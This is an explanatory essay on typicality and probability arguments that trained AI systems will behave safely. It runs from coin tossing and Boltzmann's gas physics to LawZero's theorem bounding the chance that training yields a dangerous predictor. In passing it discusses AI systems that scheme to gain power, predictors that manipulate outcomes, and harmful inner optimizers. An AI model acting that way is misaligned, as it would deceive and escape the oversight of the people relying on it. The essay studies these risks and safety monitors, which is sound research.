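# Typicality and probability arguments that trained AI systems will behave safely

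## What the argument says and the terms it needs

A typicality argument predicts how one thing will behave from how nearly all things of its kind behave. Physicists have used such arguments since the nineteenth century, for example to explain why a gas spreads through its container. Some AI researchers now apply the same reasoning to machine learning. They argue that a training procedure could produce an enormous number of different systems, and only a tiny fraction would do serious harm, so the system it does produce will almost certainly be safe.

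The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio stated the argument informally in a talk, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* (2025). He wants to train a predictor, a system that assigns probabilities to statements, without giving it goals of its own. Some possible predictors would slant their answers to gain power, but Bengio argues that they make up such a small part of the space of all predictors that training is very unlikely to pick one by chance. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues later built a theorem on the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026).

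Coin tossing is an uncontroversial example of the reasoning. Tossing a fair coin 200 times can produce any of 2²⁰⁰ (roughly 10⁶⁰) strings of heads and tails, all equally probable. Volchan (2006), in *Probability as typicality*, points out that the overwhelming majority of these strings contain between 50 and 150 heads. Fewer than one in a trillion falls outside that range. In longer runs, the proportion of heads is typically even closer to half. Among strings of 10,000 tosses, more than 99.99% have between 48% and 52% heads. We can therefore be nearly certain that a long run will be about half heads without knowing anything about the forces acting on the coin.

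### Configurations, measures and typicality

A *configuration* is one complete setting of a system. For the coins, it is one string of 200 results; for a gas, it is the position and velocity of every molecule. A *measure* is a rule that assigns a size, or a probability, to sets of configurations, much as area does for patches of ground. The fair-coin measure gives every string probability 2⁻²⁰⁰, so the probability of any set is the number of strings in it divided by 2²⁰⁰.

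A property is *typical* if the configurations that lack it form a set of very small measure. Volchan makes this exact by requiring the exceptions to have measure no greater than a tolerance ε, a number far below one. In 200 coin tosses, having between 50 and 150 heads is typical even with a tolerance of one in a trillion. The string of 200 heads is atypical, although it has the same probability as any jumbled-looking string, because it belongs to the small set of lopsided strings.

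Typicality is relative to a measure. Suppose the coin is bent and lands heads nine times in ten. The same 2²⁰⁰ strings are possible, but the typical string now has around 180 heads, and the strings with 50 to 150 heads have a total measure of about one in a billion. Volchan leaves open how to justify choosing one measure over another.

"Typical" and "probable" do not mean quite the same thing. *Gibbs and Boltzmann Entropy in Classical and Quantum Mechanics* (2019) illustrates the difference with the digits of π, which presumably pass the usual tests for looking random, as most sequences of digits do, although no random process generated them. On this view, a measure of typicality serves mainly to make the word "most" precise. *On the foundations of statistical mechanics* (2024) concludes that if a measure is used only for this, a statement such as "this set has measure one third" means little,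 since a third is neither nearly everything nor nearly nothing. The safety argument needs more than a precise sense of "most", because its conclusion is about the chance that a real training run yields a harmful system. It has to connect what is true of most possible systems to what training produces.

### Networks and where they come from

In the AI case, the system is a neural network, a very large formula whose adjustable numbers are called *weights*. A configuration is one complete set of values for the weights. In a language model, the weights determine how the network turns a passage of text into probabilities for the next word.

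The *learned policy* is the mapping from inputs to outputs or actions that a trained network computes, such as which reply a chatbot gives to each possible message. Different weights can produce the same policy. For example, if two units in the middle of a network trade places along with all their connections, the weights change but the policy does not. Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues (2020), in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?*, describe the relation as a map from each setting θ of the weights to the function f that the network computes. This map turns a measure on weights into a measure on functions.

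*Loss* measures how badly a network does on its training examples. Under one common formula, the loss on a word is about 0.1 if the network gave the correct word a probability of 0.9, and about 2.3 if it gave that word a probability of 0.1. Training changes the network's weights in many small steps, each meant to lower the loss on a small random sample of examples.

Two probability distributions matter for everything that follows. Before training starts, a program draws the weights at random from the *initialization distribution*; Mingard and colleagues used a bell curve with its extreme ends cut off. The *training distribution over networks* describes what comes out at the other end. It is the spread of finished networks that a developer would get by running the same training procedure over and over, with a fresh random start and fresh random steps each time. (It has nothing to do with the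 distribution of the training data, which the similar name might suggest.)

For small networks, researchers can estimate this second distribution directly. Mingard and colleagues took simple two-class tasks, such as image classification, and trained between 10,000 and a million networks on the same examples. They stopped training each network once it classified every training example correctly. They then recorded its labels for a separate set of test inputs, treated that list of labels as the network's function, and counted how often each function appeared.

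Nobody can afford to train a large language model a million times, but smaller collections of runs exist. *PolyPythias* (2025) covers fifty training runs, ten at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The runs at each size differ only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting weights and the order of the data. Most runs went similarly, with a few outliers. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-word probabilities of models trained with different seeds. These probabilities first became more similar, then diverged sharply, then slowly converged again, though in the smaller models they never fully reconverged. The models agreed more on frequent words than on rare ones. A developer who trains one large model gets only one of the varied models that different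 seeds could have produced.

### The argument in four premises

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. A stated space of configurations has a stated measure.
2. The dangerous set, meaning the configurations that would cause a specified harm with more than a specified probability, is tiny under that measure.
3. The process that produces the real system does not favour the dangerous set much more than that measure does.
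4. Deployment does not seek out the system's rare failures.

Therefore the system will almost certainly behave safely.

The coin example has all four parts if lopsided strings stand for dangerous networks. The space is the 2²⁰⁰ strings, and the measure weights them equally. Fewer than one string in a trillion is lopsided. Premise 3 holds if somebody tosses a fair coin, and fails if somebody lays the coins out by hand with the heads showing. Premise 4 is easier to see in a longer record. Ten million tosses will come out very close to half heads, but a person who searches that record for twenty heads in a row will find them about 99 times in 100. That run matters only if something searches for it or reacts to it.

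Bengio expects premise 2 to hold for AI because, he argues, causing serious harm against human resistance takes a long series of well-chosen steps. The talk illustrates this with the board game Go. Against a reasonable opponent, perhaps one move in a hundred is good enough, and a game needs about a hundred such moves, so a player who moved at random would win with probability 0.01¹⁰⁰, or 10⁻²⁰⁰. Similarly, a predictor that manipulated people into handing over power would have to get a great many outputs right, and few of the possible predictors do.

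Premise 3 has a simple quantitative form. Write D for the dangerous set, μ for the measure in premise 1 and ν for the training distribution over networks. The premise then states that

ν(D) ≤ C × μ(D)

for some modest number C. When μ is the initialization distribution, C caps the *enrichment*, the factor by which training raises the share of dangerous networks above their share at the start. Suppose one network in a trillion is dangerous at initialization. If training multiplies that share by a thousand, one finished network in a billion is dangerous, which most people would accept. If training could multiply it by a trillion, the inequality would allow every finished network to be dangerous. LawZero's theorem has this shape, with the comparison made among networks of similar loss.

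The same form of argument can lead to the conclusion that a trained system will almost certainly be harmful, if safe systems take the place of the dangerous set. A LessWrong post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, gives the general pattern, known as a *counting argument*. If a space holds many more Xs than Ys, we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y. Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, sets out a version about AI systems that behave well in training only to gain power later. In this version, a very wide range of goals would motivate such behaviour, while the other goals that earn high reward are fairly specific, so training will probably produce a goal from the wide range. Carlsmith adds that the space of goals seems to be infinite, so the argument needs a measure rather than a literal count, which is premise 1 again. Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, makes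 the strongest claim, that perfectly safe policies have measure zero.

### Three claims about rarity

"The system will almost certainly behave safely" can mean several things, and it is easy to establish one of them and then rely on another. The candidates are these:

- Few networks are dangerous.
- A given network rarely acts dangerously.
- A long deployment will probably contain no disaster.

Each claim has its own source of chance. The claim that few networks are dangerous concerns the distribution over networks that training produces, so the chance lies in which network the developer gets. The claim that a given network rarely acts dangerously holds the network fixed and varies the inputs. Yao defines a policy's error this way, as the measure of the set of inputs on which it acts unsafely. This measure is over messages or situations, whereas the earlier ones were over weights. Bengio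 and colleagues also distinguish the randomness in one predictor's actions from the distribution of predictors that training yields, and their theorem is about the distribution. The claim about a long deployment concerns one whole history of use, however many actions it contains.

Dangerous networks can be extremely rare even when the network we have misbehaves every day. Suppose a network counts as dangerous if it acts harmfully on more than one input in a hundred, and only one network in a million is dangerous. Each of the other 999,999 may still act harmfully on one input in two hundred, or about five of every thousand requests.

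Suppose a network acts dangerously on one input in a million, and a single such act is a disaster. Over ten million inputs, each with the same independent chance of triggering the failure, the expected number of disasters is ten. The chance of having none is (1 − 10⁻⁶) raised to the power of ten million, which is about e⁻¹⁰, or one in 22,000.

A deployment without incidents does not show that dangerous networks are rare. If half of all networks acted harmfully on 2% of inputs, but the operator's filter blocked exactly those inputs, a deployment of any length would still have none.

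The gap between the claims depends partly on what "dangerous" means. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor dangerous if its whole deployment, with a safety filter in place, would raise the odds of a specified harm past a set threshold. Under that definition, the claim about networks already takes the length of the deployment into account. But the filter judges one answer at a time, and many answers that each pass could still add up to a larger risk. Bengio and colleagues therefore add a separate condition, that even the ideal predictor's full deployment stays below the threshold. Somebody has to check or assume this condition for each harm and each way of using the system.

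## How typicality explains the behaviour of a gas

If somebody removes a partition that holds a gas in the left half of a box, the gas soon fills the whole box. Nobody ever sees the gas return to the left half, although the laws that govern its molecules allow it. In the late nineteenth century the Austrian physicist Ludwig Boltzmann explained this one-way behaviour by comparing the sizes of sets of configurations of the molecules. Physicists and philosophers have argued over his explanation ever since, and in doing so have worked out what a typicality argument needs to succeed.

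### Microstates, macrostates and entropy

Physicists usually describe a gas's configuration, or *microstate*, by the position and momentum (mass times velocity) of each molecule. Position and momentum take three numbers each, so the microstate of N molecules is a single point in a space of 6N dimensions, called *phase space*. As the molecules move and collide, this point traces a path. The energy of an isolated gas stays constant, so the path never leaves the *energy surface*, the set of microstates with that energy.

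A *macrostate* is a coarse description that a great many microstates share. Goldstein, in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics* (2001), defines it by dividing the possible positions and momenta of one molecule into cells that are tiny on an everyday scale but big enough to hold many molecules. The macrostate is the approximate number of molecules in each cell. Swapping two molecules changes the microstate but not the macrostate.

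If the cells contain n₁, n₂, n₃ and so on, the number of ways to assign N labelled molecules to them is

N! / (n₁! × n₂! × n₃! × …).

Frigg and Werndl (2022) explain in *Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics* that a macrostate's volume in phase space is proportional to the number of ways of assigning molecules to cells that produce it. If a box of 100 molecules is divided into two cells, its left and right halves, exactly one assignment puts every molecule on the left, while about 10²⁹ put fifty on each side.

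Boltzmann defined the *entropy* S of a microstate X through the volume |Γ(X)| of the macrostate Γ(X) to which it belongs:

S(X) = k log |Γ(X)|

The constant k converts the result to the usual physical units. The logarithm turns volumes that differ by enormous factors into manageable numbers, and makes entropy grow in proportion to the number of molecules. *Equilibrium*, in which the gas fills the box evenly, is the macrostate with by far the largest volume and so the highest entropy.

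Requiring one molecule to be in the left half halves the available volume, and each further molecule halves it again. For 100 molecules, the share of the volume with all of them on the left is therefore 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 in 10³¹. Ten more molecules make the share about a thousand times smaller. For the 10²⁰ molecules in Goldstein's example, the share written as a decimal has about 3 × 10¹⁹ zeros after the point before the first nonzero digit.

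Milder unevenness also becomes rare, but only in gases with many molecules. With 100 molecules, the left half contains between 40 and 60 of them in about 96% of the volume, so noticeable unevenness is still fairly common. With 10²⁰ molecules, the fraction on the left differs from a half by more than a millionth in less than one part in 10^(86,000,000) of the volume.

These calculations treat the molecules as if they exerted no forces on one another. Frigg and Werndl point out that Boltzmann's counting argument strictly applies only to such ideal gases. It is a fair approximation for thin gases but does not cover liquids and solids.

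### Why the gas leaves the corner

The size of the equilibrium region does not by itself explain why a gas moves into it. Boltzmann's explanation also requires that nearly all the microstates, by volume, in the small region where the gas starts lie on paths that soon reach equilibrium and stay there for a very long time.

A simplified gas shows how this can happen. Suppose 100 molecules pass freely through one another and bounce off the walls, and consider all the ways they could start in the left half with a range of velocities. Fast and slow molecules soon reach the walls at different times. After enough bounces, about half of the possible starts for any one molecule place it on the left at a given moment. The share of starts that place all 100 there at that moment is therefore about 2⁻¹⁰⁰ again. This time the figure depends on how the molecules move, because if they all stood still, they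 would all stay on the left.

Real molecules collide, which makes a proof much harder. Volchan describes the best rigorous result, Oscar Lanford's theorem about a very thin gas of hard spheres. Lanford showed that for the vast majority of microstates matching a given starting density, the gas follows Boltzmann's equation, under which entropy rises. But the proof covers only about a fifth of the average time between a molecule's collisions.

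From some starting microstates, a gas will contract instead of spreading. Reversing every velocity in a gas that has just spread produces one such microstate, from which the gas will return to its corner, and the physicist Josef Loschmidt based an objection on this. Ernst Zermelo based another on Henri Poincaré's proof that almost every path eventually comes back arbitrarily close to its starting point, which means that even a gas that spreads out must one day return to the left half. Boltzmann compared Zermelo to a dice player who calculates that a run of a thousand ones is possible, has never seen one, and concludes that the dice are loaded. Goldstein puts the wait for a gas of 10²⁰ molecules at around 10 to the power of 10²⁰, a number so large that it hardly matters whether the unit is seconds or years. The explanation therefore holds for any period over which someone might observe the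 gas, but not for all time.

### What supports the volume measure

"Nearly all" has meant "nearly all by phase-space volume" throughout. The main support for that choice is *Liouville's theorem*: if every microstate in a set evolves for the same length of time, the set may stretch and fold, but its volume stays the same. The reason lies in the form of the laws of motion. Write H for the energy as a function of a position q and a momentum p. Then

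dq/dt = ∂H/∂p and dp/dt = −∂H/∂q.

The rate at which this flow expands a small region is ∂/∂q(∂H/∂p) − ∂/∂p(∂H/∂q), and the two terms cancel. For example, when a molecule moves freely along a line, a rectangle of possible positions and momenta becomes a parallelogram, because faster molecules travel further. Its base and height stay the same, so its area does too.

If the dynamics did not preserve the measure, a negligible set of microstates could evolve to fill most of the space a minute later without gaining any members. *Justifying Typicality Measures of Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics and Dynamical Systems* (Werndl 2013) therefore treats preservation as part of the definition of a typicality measure.

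Goldstein also asks that the measure be natural, meaning that people could have agreed on it before they considered the behaviour in question. Volume meets this test because the laws of motion already use positions and momenta as their coordinates. A measure picked afterwards to make the observed behaviour typical would explain nothing.

Another kind of support would be to show that the exact choice of measure hardly matters. One measure is *absolutely continuous* with respect to a second if it gives zero to every set to which the second gives zero. When this holds in both directions, the two measures give zero to exactly the same sets. Hubert (2020), in *Reviving Frequentism*, goes too far in claiming that every measure absolutely continuous with respect to volume makes the same behaviour typical as volume does. A measure that is proportional to volume on the microstates with every molecule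 on the left, and zero elsewhere, is absolutely continuous with respect to volume. Yet it gives zero to all the evenly spread microstates, which make up almost the whole of the volume.

Even two-way agreement concerns only which sets have measure zero, and the exceptions in a real gas have a small but positive measure. For example, the fair and bent coins from earlier agree about which sets have measure zero, because both give every string a positive probability, but they disagree about which strings are typical.

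The same can happen with a gas. Suppose a measure puts each molecule on the left with probability 0.51, independently of the others, and is otherwise like volume. It assigns measure zero to exactly the same sets as volume does. But with 10²⁰ molecules, a gas that is typical by this measure has about 51% of them on the left, which is extremely atypical by volume.

For small sets, Werndl uses a stronger condition. Whenever a set has measure at most ε₁ under one measure, it must have measure at most ε₂ under the other, where both numbers are very small, and a similar condition must hold in the other direction. One way to guarantee this is to cap the *density ratio*, which is how many times more probable a configuration is under one measure than under the other. If the ratio never exceeds C, a set with measure ε₁ under the first has measure at most C × ε₁ under the second.

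For a gas, C can be enormous. If the exceptions occupy one part in 10⁸⁶'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰, they remain negligible even under a measure that favours them by a factor of 10⁸⁰'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰. The 51% measure exceeds even this factor, because it favours the left by only 1.02 per molecule but this multiplies across 10²⁰ molecules. A small bias repeated across all the parts of a system can therefore have a larger effect than a huge one-off distortion.

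### Two attempts to derive the measure

In 2012, the philosopher Itamar Pitowsky proposed deriving the right measure from counting. For strings of n zeros and ones, he took the measure of a set to be the number of strings in it divided by 2ⁿ. Letting n grow without limit gives a measure on infinite strings. He then read each infinite string as the binary expansion of a number between 0 and 1, which turns the measure on strings into ordinary length. He concluded that length is the correct typicality measure on that interval, and argued that other spaces reduce to this case.

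Werndl objects that binary expansion is only one of infinitely many ways to match strings with numbers, and that other ways yield other measures. The recipe also doesn't depend on the dynamics. Consider the *logistic map*, a rule that repeatedly replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x). One application sends the interval from 0.45 to 0.55, which has length 0.1, into the interval from 0.99 to 1, which has length 0.01, so the map does not preserve length. The measure that mathematicians use for this system has density 1/(π√(x(1 − x))), which is high near 0 and 1, and it gives both intervals about 0.064.

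Preservation alone cannot pick out a measure either, because if nothing ever moves, the dynamics preserve every measure. Werndl's own proposal adds assumptions about how real systems are prepared. No experimenter can place molecules exactly, so she assumes that shifting a region of phase space very slightly changes the probability of starting in it only slightly. David Malament and Sandy Zabell had shown that this condition is equivalent to absolute continuity with respect to volume. Werndl also assumes that every open region has a positive probability under at least one possible way of preparing the system.

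Werndl then requires a typicality measure to meet two conditions. The dynamics must preserve it, and it must give a set measure one exactly when every such preparation gives that set probability one. The volume measure on the energy surface meets both conditions, and any other measure that meets them agrees with it about which sets are typical. She grants that the assumptions about preparation can be disputed, since little is known about the real starting distributions.

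Werndl gives a parallel argument for exceptions that are merely small, but they must be small compared with the region where the gas starts. An ordinary partition puts all 100 molecules on the left, although those microstates make up only 8 parts in 10³¹ of the volume. A set can therefore be tiny by volume and still contain every starting state that an experimenter produces. If we learned only that one microstate in a billion, across the whole energy surface, fails to approach equilibrium, we could conclude nothing about this gas, because the failures could include the entire left-half region, which is far smaller. For systems whose dynamics mix most of the energy surface, Werndl therefore assumes that the exceptions are negligible even compared with the smallest macrostate.

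### Typicality and probability

Goldstein also holds that a typicality measure only makes "nearly all" precise, so it does not matter to him whether a set has measure 1/2 or 3/4. Volchan stresses that neither the laws of classical mechanics nor the starting conditions contain anything random. The measure compares the sizes of sets of starting conditions and does not represent chance or anyone's ignorance.

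Probabilities such as one third are still useful, and Hubert tries to recover them from typicality. For nearly all possible initial conditions of a universe in which people toss fair coins, long series of tosses come out close to half heads. This fits the record of the mathematician John Kerrich, who tossed a coin 10,000 times and got 5,067 heads. Hubert defines the probability of heads as the frequency that long series typically approach. A probability of one third then means that the outcome occurs in about a third of the trials in a typical long series. The one third is a frequency within a universe, and the set of universes with roughly that frequency must still have a measure close to one.

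An event nobody could repeat has no probability of this kind. Hubert accepts this limitation and leaves such cases to other accounts of probability.

The distinction matters when quoting a risk. If the exceptions have measure one in a million, we can conclude that the next gas has a one-in-a-million chance of being an exception only if we also know that gases start out in different regions roughly in proportion to the measure.

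### Does typicality explain anything?

Goldstein thinks typicality does explain the behaviour of a gas. He counts a phenomenon as explained once it holds for all but a negligible set of initial conditions, and asks what more anyone could reasonably want. He attributes physicists' certainty that perpetual motion machines are impossible more to Boltzmann's account than to the long record of failed machines. Boltzmann pointed to insurance companies, which rely on probability theory although nobody can prove that it applies to a particular case. Goldstein and Lebowitz (2004), in *On the (Boltzmann) Entropy of Nonequilibrium Systems*, argue that within each macrostate the share of microstates that violate the second law of thermodynamics (the law that entropy does not fall) shrinks exponentially as the number of molecules grows. They support this by pointing to the vast differences in size between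 macrostates.

Frigg (2009), in *Typicality and the Approach to Equilibrium in Boltzmannian Statistical Mechanics*, replies that the size of the equilibrium region cannot by itself establish that a gas will move into it. If the energy function is zero everywhere, nothing moves, and a gas in the corner stays there however large the equilibrium region is. Unconnected oscillators, such as weights on separate springs, do move but never approach equilibrium, because each keeps its own energy.

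These counterexamples refute any argument from size alone. But Goldstein told Frigg that he had never meant to rely on size alone, and he writes in his paper that the dynamics would have to be "ridiculously special" to keep a gas out of equilibrium for long. Whether that phrase is good enough is still disputed.

In *Demystifying Typicality* (2012), Frigg and Werndl propose that gases are *epsilon-ergodic*, meaning ergodic except on a set of very small measure. A system is *ergodic* if, in the long run, almost every path spends a share of its time in each region equal to that region's measure. An epsilon-ergodic gas spends nearly all its time in equilibrium from nearly every initial state, provided the exceptional set is also small compared with the starting macrostate. Frigg and Werndl's evidence concerns the Lennard-Jones potential, a standard formula for the forces between molecules. Simulations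 based on this formula closely match the measured behaviour of argon, among other gases. They argue that most slight variations of the formula give epsilon-ergodic systems, though their evidence falls short of a proof.

Goldstein considers ergodicity the wrong explanation because a path would need at least the recurrence time to explore the whole energy surface, and a gas spreads far sooner than that. Frigg and Werndl concede that their condition does not determine how fast a gas approaches equilibrium, which needs a separate argument. Lazarovici and Reichert (2014), in *Typicality, Irreversibility and the Status of Macroscopic Laws*, defend the typicality account by stressing its continuity with Boltzmann's H-theorem, his earlier derivation of rising entropy from the way molecules collide. On that reading, the account includes dynamics from the start. Frigg's counterexamples show that the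 account needs some claim about the dynamics, but nobody in this debate has proved a sufficient one for realistic gases.

### A checklist

For a gas, the argument works when all of these conditions hold:

1. The space of microstates and the measure on it are definite, and physicists could have settled on both before seeing the behaviour they want to explain.
2. The dynamics preserve the measure, so a small set of microstates stays small as it evolves.
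3. The behaviour depends on averages over a huge number of molecules, no few of which matter much, so the share of exceptions falls exponentially as the number grows.
4. The exceptions are rare within the macrostate where the gas starts, and not just within the energy surface as a whole.
5. The dynamics take nearly all of those starting microstates to equilibrium, and do it in a reasonable time.
6. Whatever prepares the gas does not favour the exceptions strongly enough to cancel out their rarity. (Why low-entropy starts are available at all is a further question, which leads back to a special initial state of the universe.)
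7. The observation ends long before the gas has had time to return to its corner.

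## The LawZero argument that dangerous predictors are rare

The most detailed argument of this kind for AI comes from LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal in June 2025. LawZero is developing a predictor called Scientist AI and plans to have its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* The theorem that Bengio and colleagues published in June 2026 and revised in July is therefore about a design. They set out how developers should train the predictor and what would make it dangerous, then bound the probability that training produces a dangerous one.

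### The predictor and its target

The predictor, Q, takes two statements and returns the probability that one is true given that the other is. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, Q assigns a probability of 0.05 to the statement that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Q keeps no record of earlier queries.

Its target is a *Bayesian posterior*, which assigns a probability to every possible causal model of the world. A causal model is a program that works out each fact from the facts that cause it. A *prior* gives each model a starting probability, higher for shorter programs. The dataset then raises the probability of models that predicted it well and lowers that of the rest. If there were only two models with equal starting probabilities, and one gave the observed data a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2, their new probabilities would be 80% and 20%. If they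 put the chance of rain tomorrow at 10% and 60% respectively, the posterior probability of rain would be 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 20%.

Nobody can carry out this calculation over all causal models, so training only approximates it. Bengio and colleagues require a loss that is zero when every answer matches the posterior, P, and positive otherwise. They call P honest because its answers depend only on the prior and the data, though those answers can still be wrong if the data are poor.

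The data also need special preparation, because an ordinary language model learns to imitate text, including text by people who are lying or pursuing goals. LawZero's design marks each record either as an established fact, such as a measurement or a proven theorem, or as a communication act. If a Flat Earth website states that the Earth accelerates upward at 9.8 m/s², the dataset records that the website made this statement. The claim that the Earth really does so is a separate statement, and the predictor has to estimate its probability from how well it would explain the rest of the data. Because the predictor needs this separation from the start, Bengio and colleagues don't build it on top of an existing language model.

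### Training that ignores consequences

A predictor can become more accurate by changing the world to fit its predictions. LawZero compares this to a footballer who plays for Brazil, predicts that Brazil will lose, and throws the game. To avoid encouraging such behaviour, Bengio and colleagues forbid any training signal that favours a predictor because of the consequences of deploying its answers. The ban covers the loss, the rule for updating the weights and the choice among saved versions. It applies whether the consequences are real, predicted or desired.

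Training may still include questions about consequences. For example, the predictor can learn to estimate how publishing a price forecast would move the market, as long as its loss depends on how close the estimate is to the posterior and not on where the market ends up. Records of what happened after deployment can go into the dataset for a later training run, but they can't influence the current one.

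Bengio and colleagues call this property *consequence-invariance*. Their formal version of it is a symmetry under reshuffling equally probable futures, which they concede is hard to check from a system's behaviour.

The ban removes one obvious way for training to create a manipulative predictor. But manipulation could still appear as a side effect of learning to predict well. Bengio and colleagues address this possibility by arguing that such predictors are rare.

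### The guardrail and the definition of danger

Before the system releases an answer, it also uses the predictor to estimate how probable a specified harm, H, is if it releases the answer and how probable H is if it withholds the answer. It compares the two probabilities using their *log-odds*. The log-odds of a probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), so adding a fixed amount to the log-odds multiplies the odds by a fixed factor.

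In LawZero's toy example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The predictor puts the chance at 55%, but it also estimates a 30% chance that releasing this figure would lead to the harm. If the chance of harm without the answer were 1%, releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by about 3.7. The system withholds any answer that would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold α, and returns "noprediction" instead.

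To decide whether a predictor is dangerous, Bengio and colleagues compare two probabilities of H over a whole deployment, one with Q behind its guardrail and one with every answer withheld:

a(Q) = log-odds of H with Q deployed − log-odds of H with every answer withheld

A negative difference counts as zero. Q is dangerous if a(Q) exceeds A_safe, a limit the designers choose. With A_safe = 0.1, for instance, a deployment is allowed to raise the chance of harm from 1% to about 1.1%.

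Both probabilities in this definition come from the honest posterior P, and the predictor's own estimates matter only in determining what gets past the guardrail. The definition therefore doesn't depend on what happens inside the network. A predictor can count as dangerous because of unlucky mistakes, while a hidden goal that never affects anything doesn't make it dangerous. But if P underestimates some harm, perhaps because the data contain no evidence of how it could come about, the definition will classify predictors that cause it as safe.

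Designers also have to relate the two thresholds. Suppose a deployment releases 1,000 answers and the increases in log-odds add up. The limit per answer must then be at most 0.0001 to guarantee a total within 0.1. Bengio and colleagues suggest a fixed limit per answer or a running risk budget, but leave the details to future work.

### The informal argument

Bengio and colleagues build the informal argument from three components, which they label S1, S2 and S3.

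S1 applies Bengio's point about long series of well-chosen steps to the guardrail. To cause a harm that a single wrong answer is unlikely to cause, the predictor would have to underestimate the risk on many relevant queries, in ways that fit together. In S1's example of a chatbot that slowly damages its users' mental health, the errors would have to continue over many conversations. A rough calculation that treats 10,000 errors as independent gives a share of 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰.

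S2 is the claim that few predictors make such a pattern of errors. Almost no untrained network can do anything complicated, so the fact that almost none could carry out a complicated harmful plan is little reassurance on its own. Bengio and colleagues therefore compare predictors of similar accuracy. They divide the range of possible losses into narrow intervals of equal width and call the set of predictors in one interval a *loss band*. Predictors in a band can be wrong by the same total amount in very many ways, and according to S2, only a tiny share of these ways support H.

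S3 is the claim that training doesn't pick out this tiny share. Training moves predictors towards lower loss. Within a band, it may also favour some predictors over others, such as those in flatter parts of the loss landscape. Bengio and colleagues argue that any such preference would favour dangerous predictors only by accident, because no training signal depends on whether a predictor is dangerous.

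The LawZero argument also applies to an *inner optimizer*, a part of the network that has come to pursue a goal of its own. Such an optimizer could do harm only by causing coordinated errors, so any predictor with a harmful inner optimizer already belongs to the dangerous set. Whether such predictors are rare depends on S2 and S3.

### Theorem 5.26 and its proof

As before, D is the dangerous set. Here μ is the initialization distribution, and ν_t is the distribution of predictors after t training steps. For a loss band B, μ(D | B) is the share of dangerous predictors among the randomly initialized ones that happen to fall in B. The theorem uses two constants:

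- R_shell is the largest value of μ(D | B) over all bands.
- C_bad caps the enrichment within a band. At every step t and in every band B that training reaches, ν_t(D | B) ≤ C_bad × μ(D | B).

The theorem states that at every training step

ν_t(D) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

The proof takes three lines:

1. Split the dangerous predictors by band: ν_t(D) = Σ ν_t(D | B) × ν_t(B).
2. In each band, ν_t(D | B) ≤ C_bad × μ(D | B) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.
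3. The band probabilities ν_t(B) add up to one, so ν_t(D) ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

For example, suppose that after some number of steps, 70% of training runs are in a band where one in ten million initial predictors is dangerous, and 30% are in a band where one in a million is dangerous. If no other band has a higher fraction, R_shell is one in a million. If training enriches the dangerous set by at most a factor of 50 in any band, the theorem caps the chance of a dangerous predictor at 5 in 100,000.

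The proof assumes a cap on enrichment, and the rest is algebra, as Bengio and colleagues acknowledge. It does not use the honest target, the special dataset or the ban on rewarding consequences, so the same inequality would hold for any training procedure and any set D that met the cap. The design matters because it gives reasons to expect the two constants to be small.

The theorem formally requires only that C_bad be finite. A finite C_bad always exists if there are finitely many bands and each starts with some dangerous predictors, because no share can exceed one. For example, training can't multiply a share of one in a million by more than a million. But a C_bad large enough to cover every possible enrichment makes the product at least one, and then the theorem rules nothing out. Bengio and colleagues also assume that ν_t is absolutely continuous with respect to μ, because if μ gave a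 set zero and ν_t gave it more, no multiple of μ's value would be large enough.

The theorem bounds the risk at each step separately. A developer who saves 1,000 versions of a predictor and deploys one could face as much as 1,000 times the bounded risk if the selection method happened to favour dangerous versions, so it matters that the ban on rewarding consequences also covers the choice among saved versions.

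### The four-term bound

Appendix B of the paper breaks the risk within one band into four parts:

ν_t(D | B) ≤ exp[K_B(t) + K_B^μ + log N_H(B) − d_B × Ψ_B]

The logarithm is natural. The three added terms make dangerous predictors more common, and the subtracted term makes them rarer.

The subtracted term, d_B × Ψ_B, measures sparsity. The dimension d_B is roughly the number of independent ways a predictor in the band can be wrong, and Ψ_B is how much rarity each dimension adds. Bengio and colleagues assume that at most a share exp(−d_B × Ψ_B) of the band fits any one harmful pattern of errors. They measure this share with a neutral reference distribution, a stand-in for spreading probability evenly over the band.

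N_H(B) is the number of harmful patterns. Any one of them is enough for danger, so the bound adds up their shares. A thousand patterns make the bound a thousand times larger than one pattern would, which adds ln(1000), or about 6.9, to the exponent.

K_B^μ measures how much more probable dangerous predictors are under the real initialization than under the neutral reference. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a good initialization could even lower the risk. If an untrained predictor's estimates start near one half, it will seldom assign a harm the very low probability that a dangerous false negative requires.

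This doesn't help with the guardrail in the theorem, which compares two estimates of the probability of harm rather than comparing one estimate with a fixed limit. If a predictor answers one half to both, the estimated risk doesn't increase, so the guardrail blocks nothing. The predictor's own predictions would be too uninformative to do much damage, but it would be useless for monitoring another AI system. According to Be Giant, LawZero wants to use its predictor first to monitor systems such as Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini.

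K_B(t) measures how well the information available to training identifies dangerous predictors. This information includes gradients (the directions in which small changes to the weights alter the loss), the remaining errors and the curvature of the loss landscape. Suppose one in a million predictors in a band is dangerous, but one in a thousand is dangerous among those with a particular kind of gradient. Then K_B(t) is at least log 1,000, or about 6.9. If some kind of gradient occurred only in dangerous predictors, K_B(t) would completely offset their initial rarity.

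Bengio and colleagues point out that K_B(t) is a worst case, because training may not favour the most revealing gradients. The relevant quantity is the weight that training gives dangerous predictors on average. They also assume that training reweights the predictors in a band only through the listed information.

### How rare a round loss band makes danger

Bengio and colleagues work out the sparsity term for an idealized band. If the loss were the sum of squared errors, all predictors with the same loss would lie on a sphere centred on the honest posterior. Each point on the sphere would distribute the same amount of error differently.

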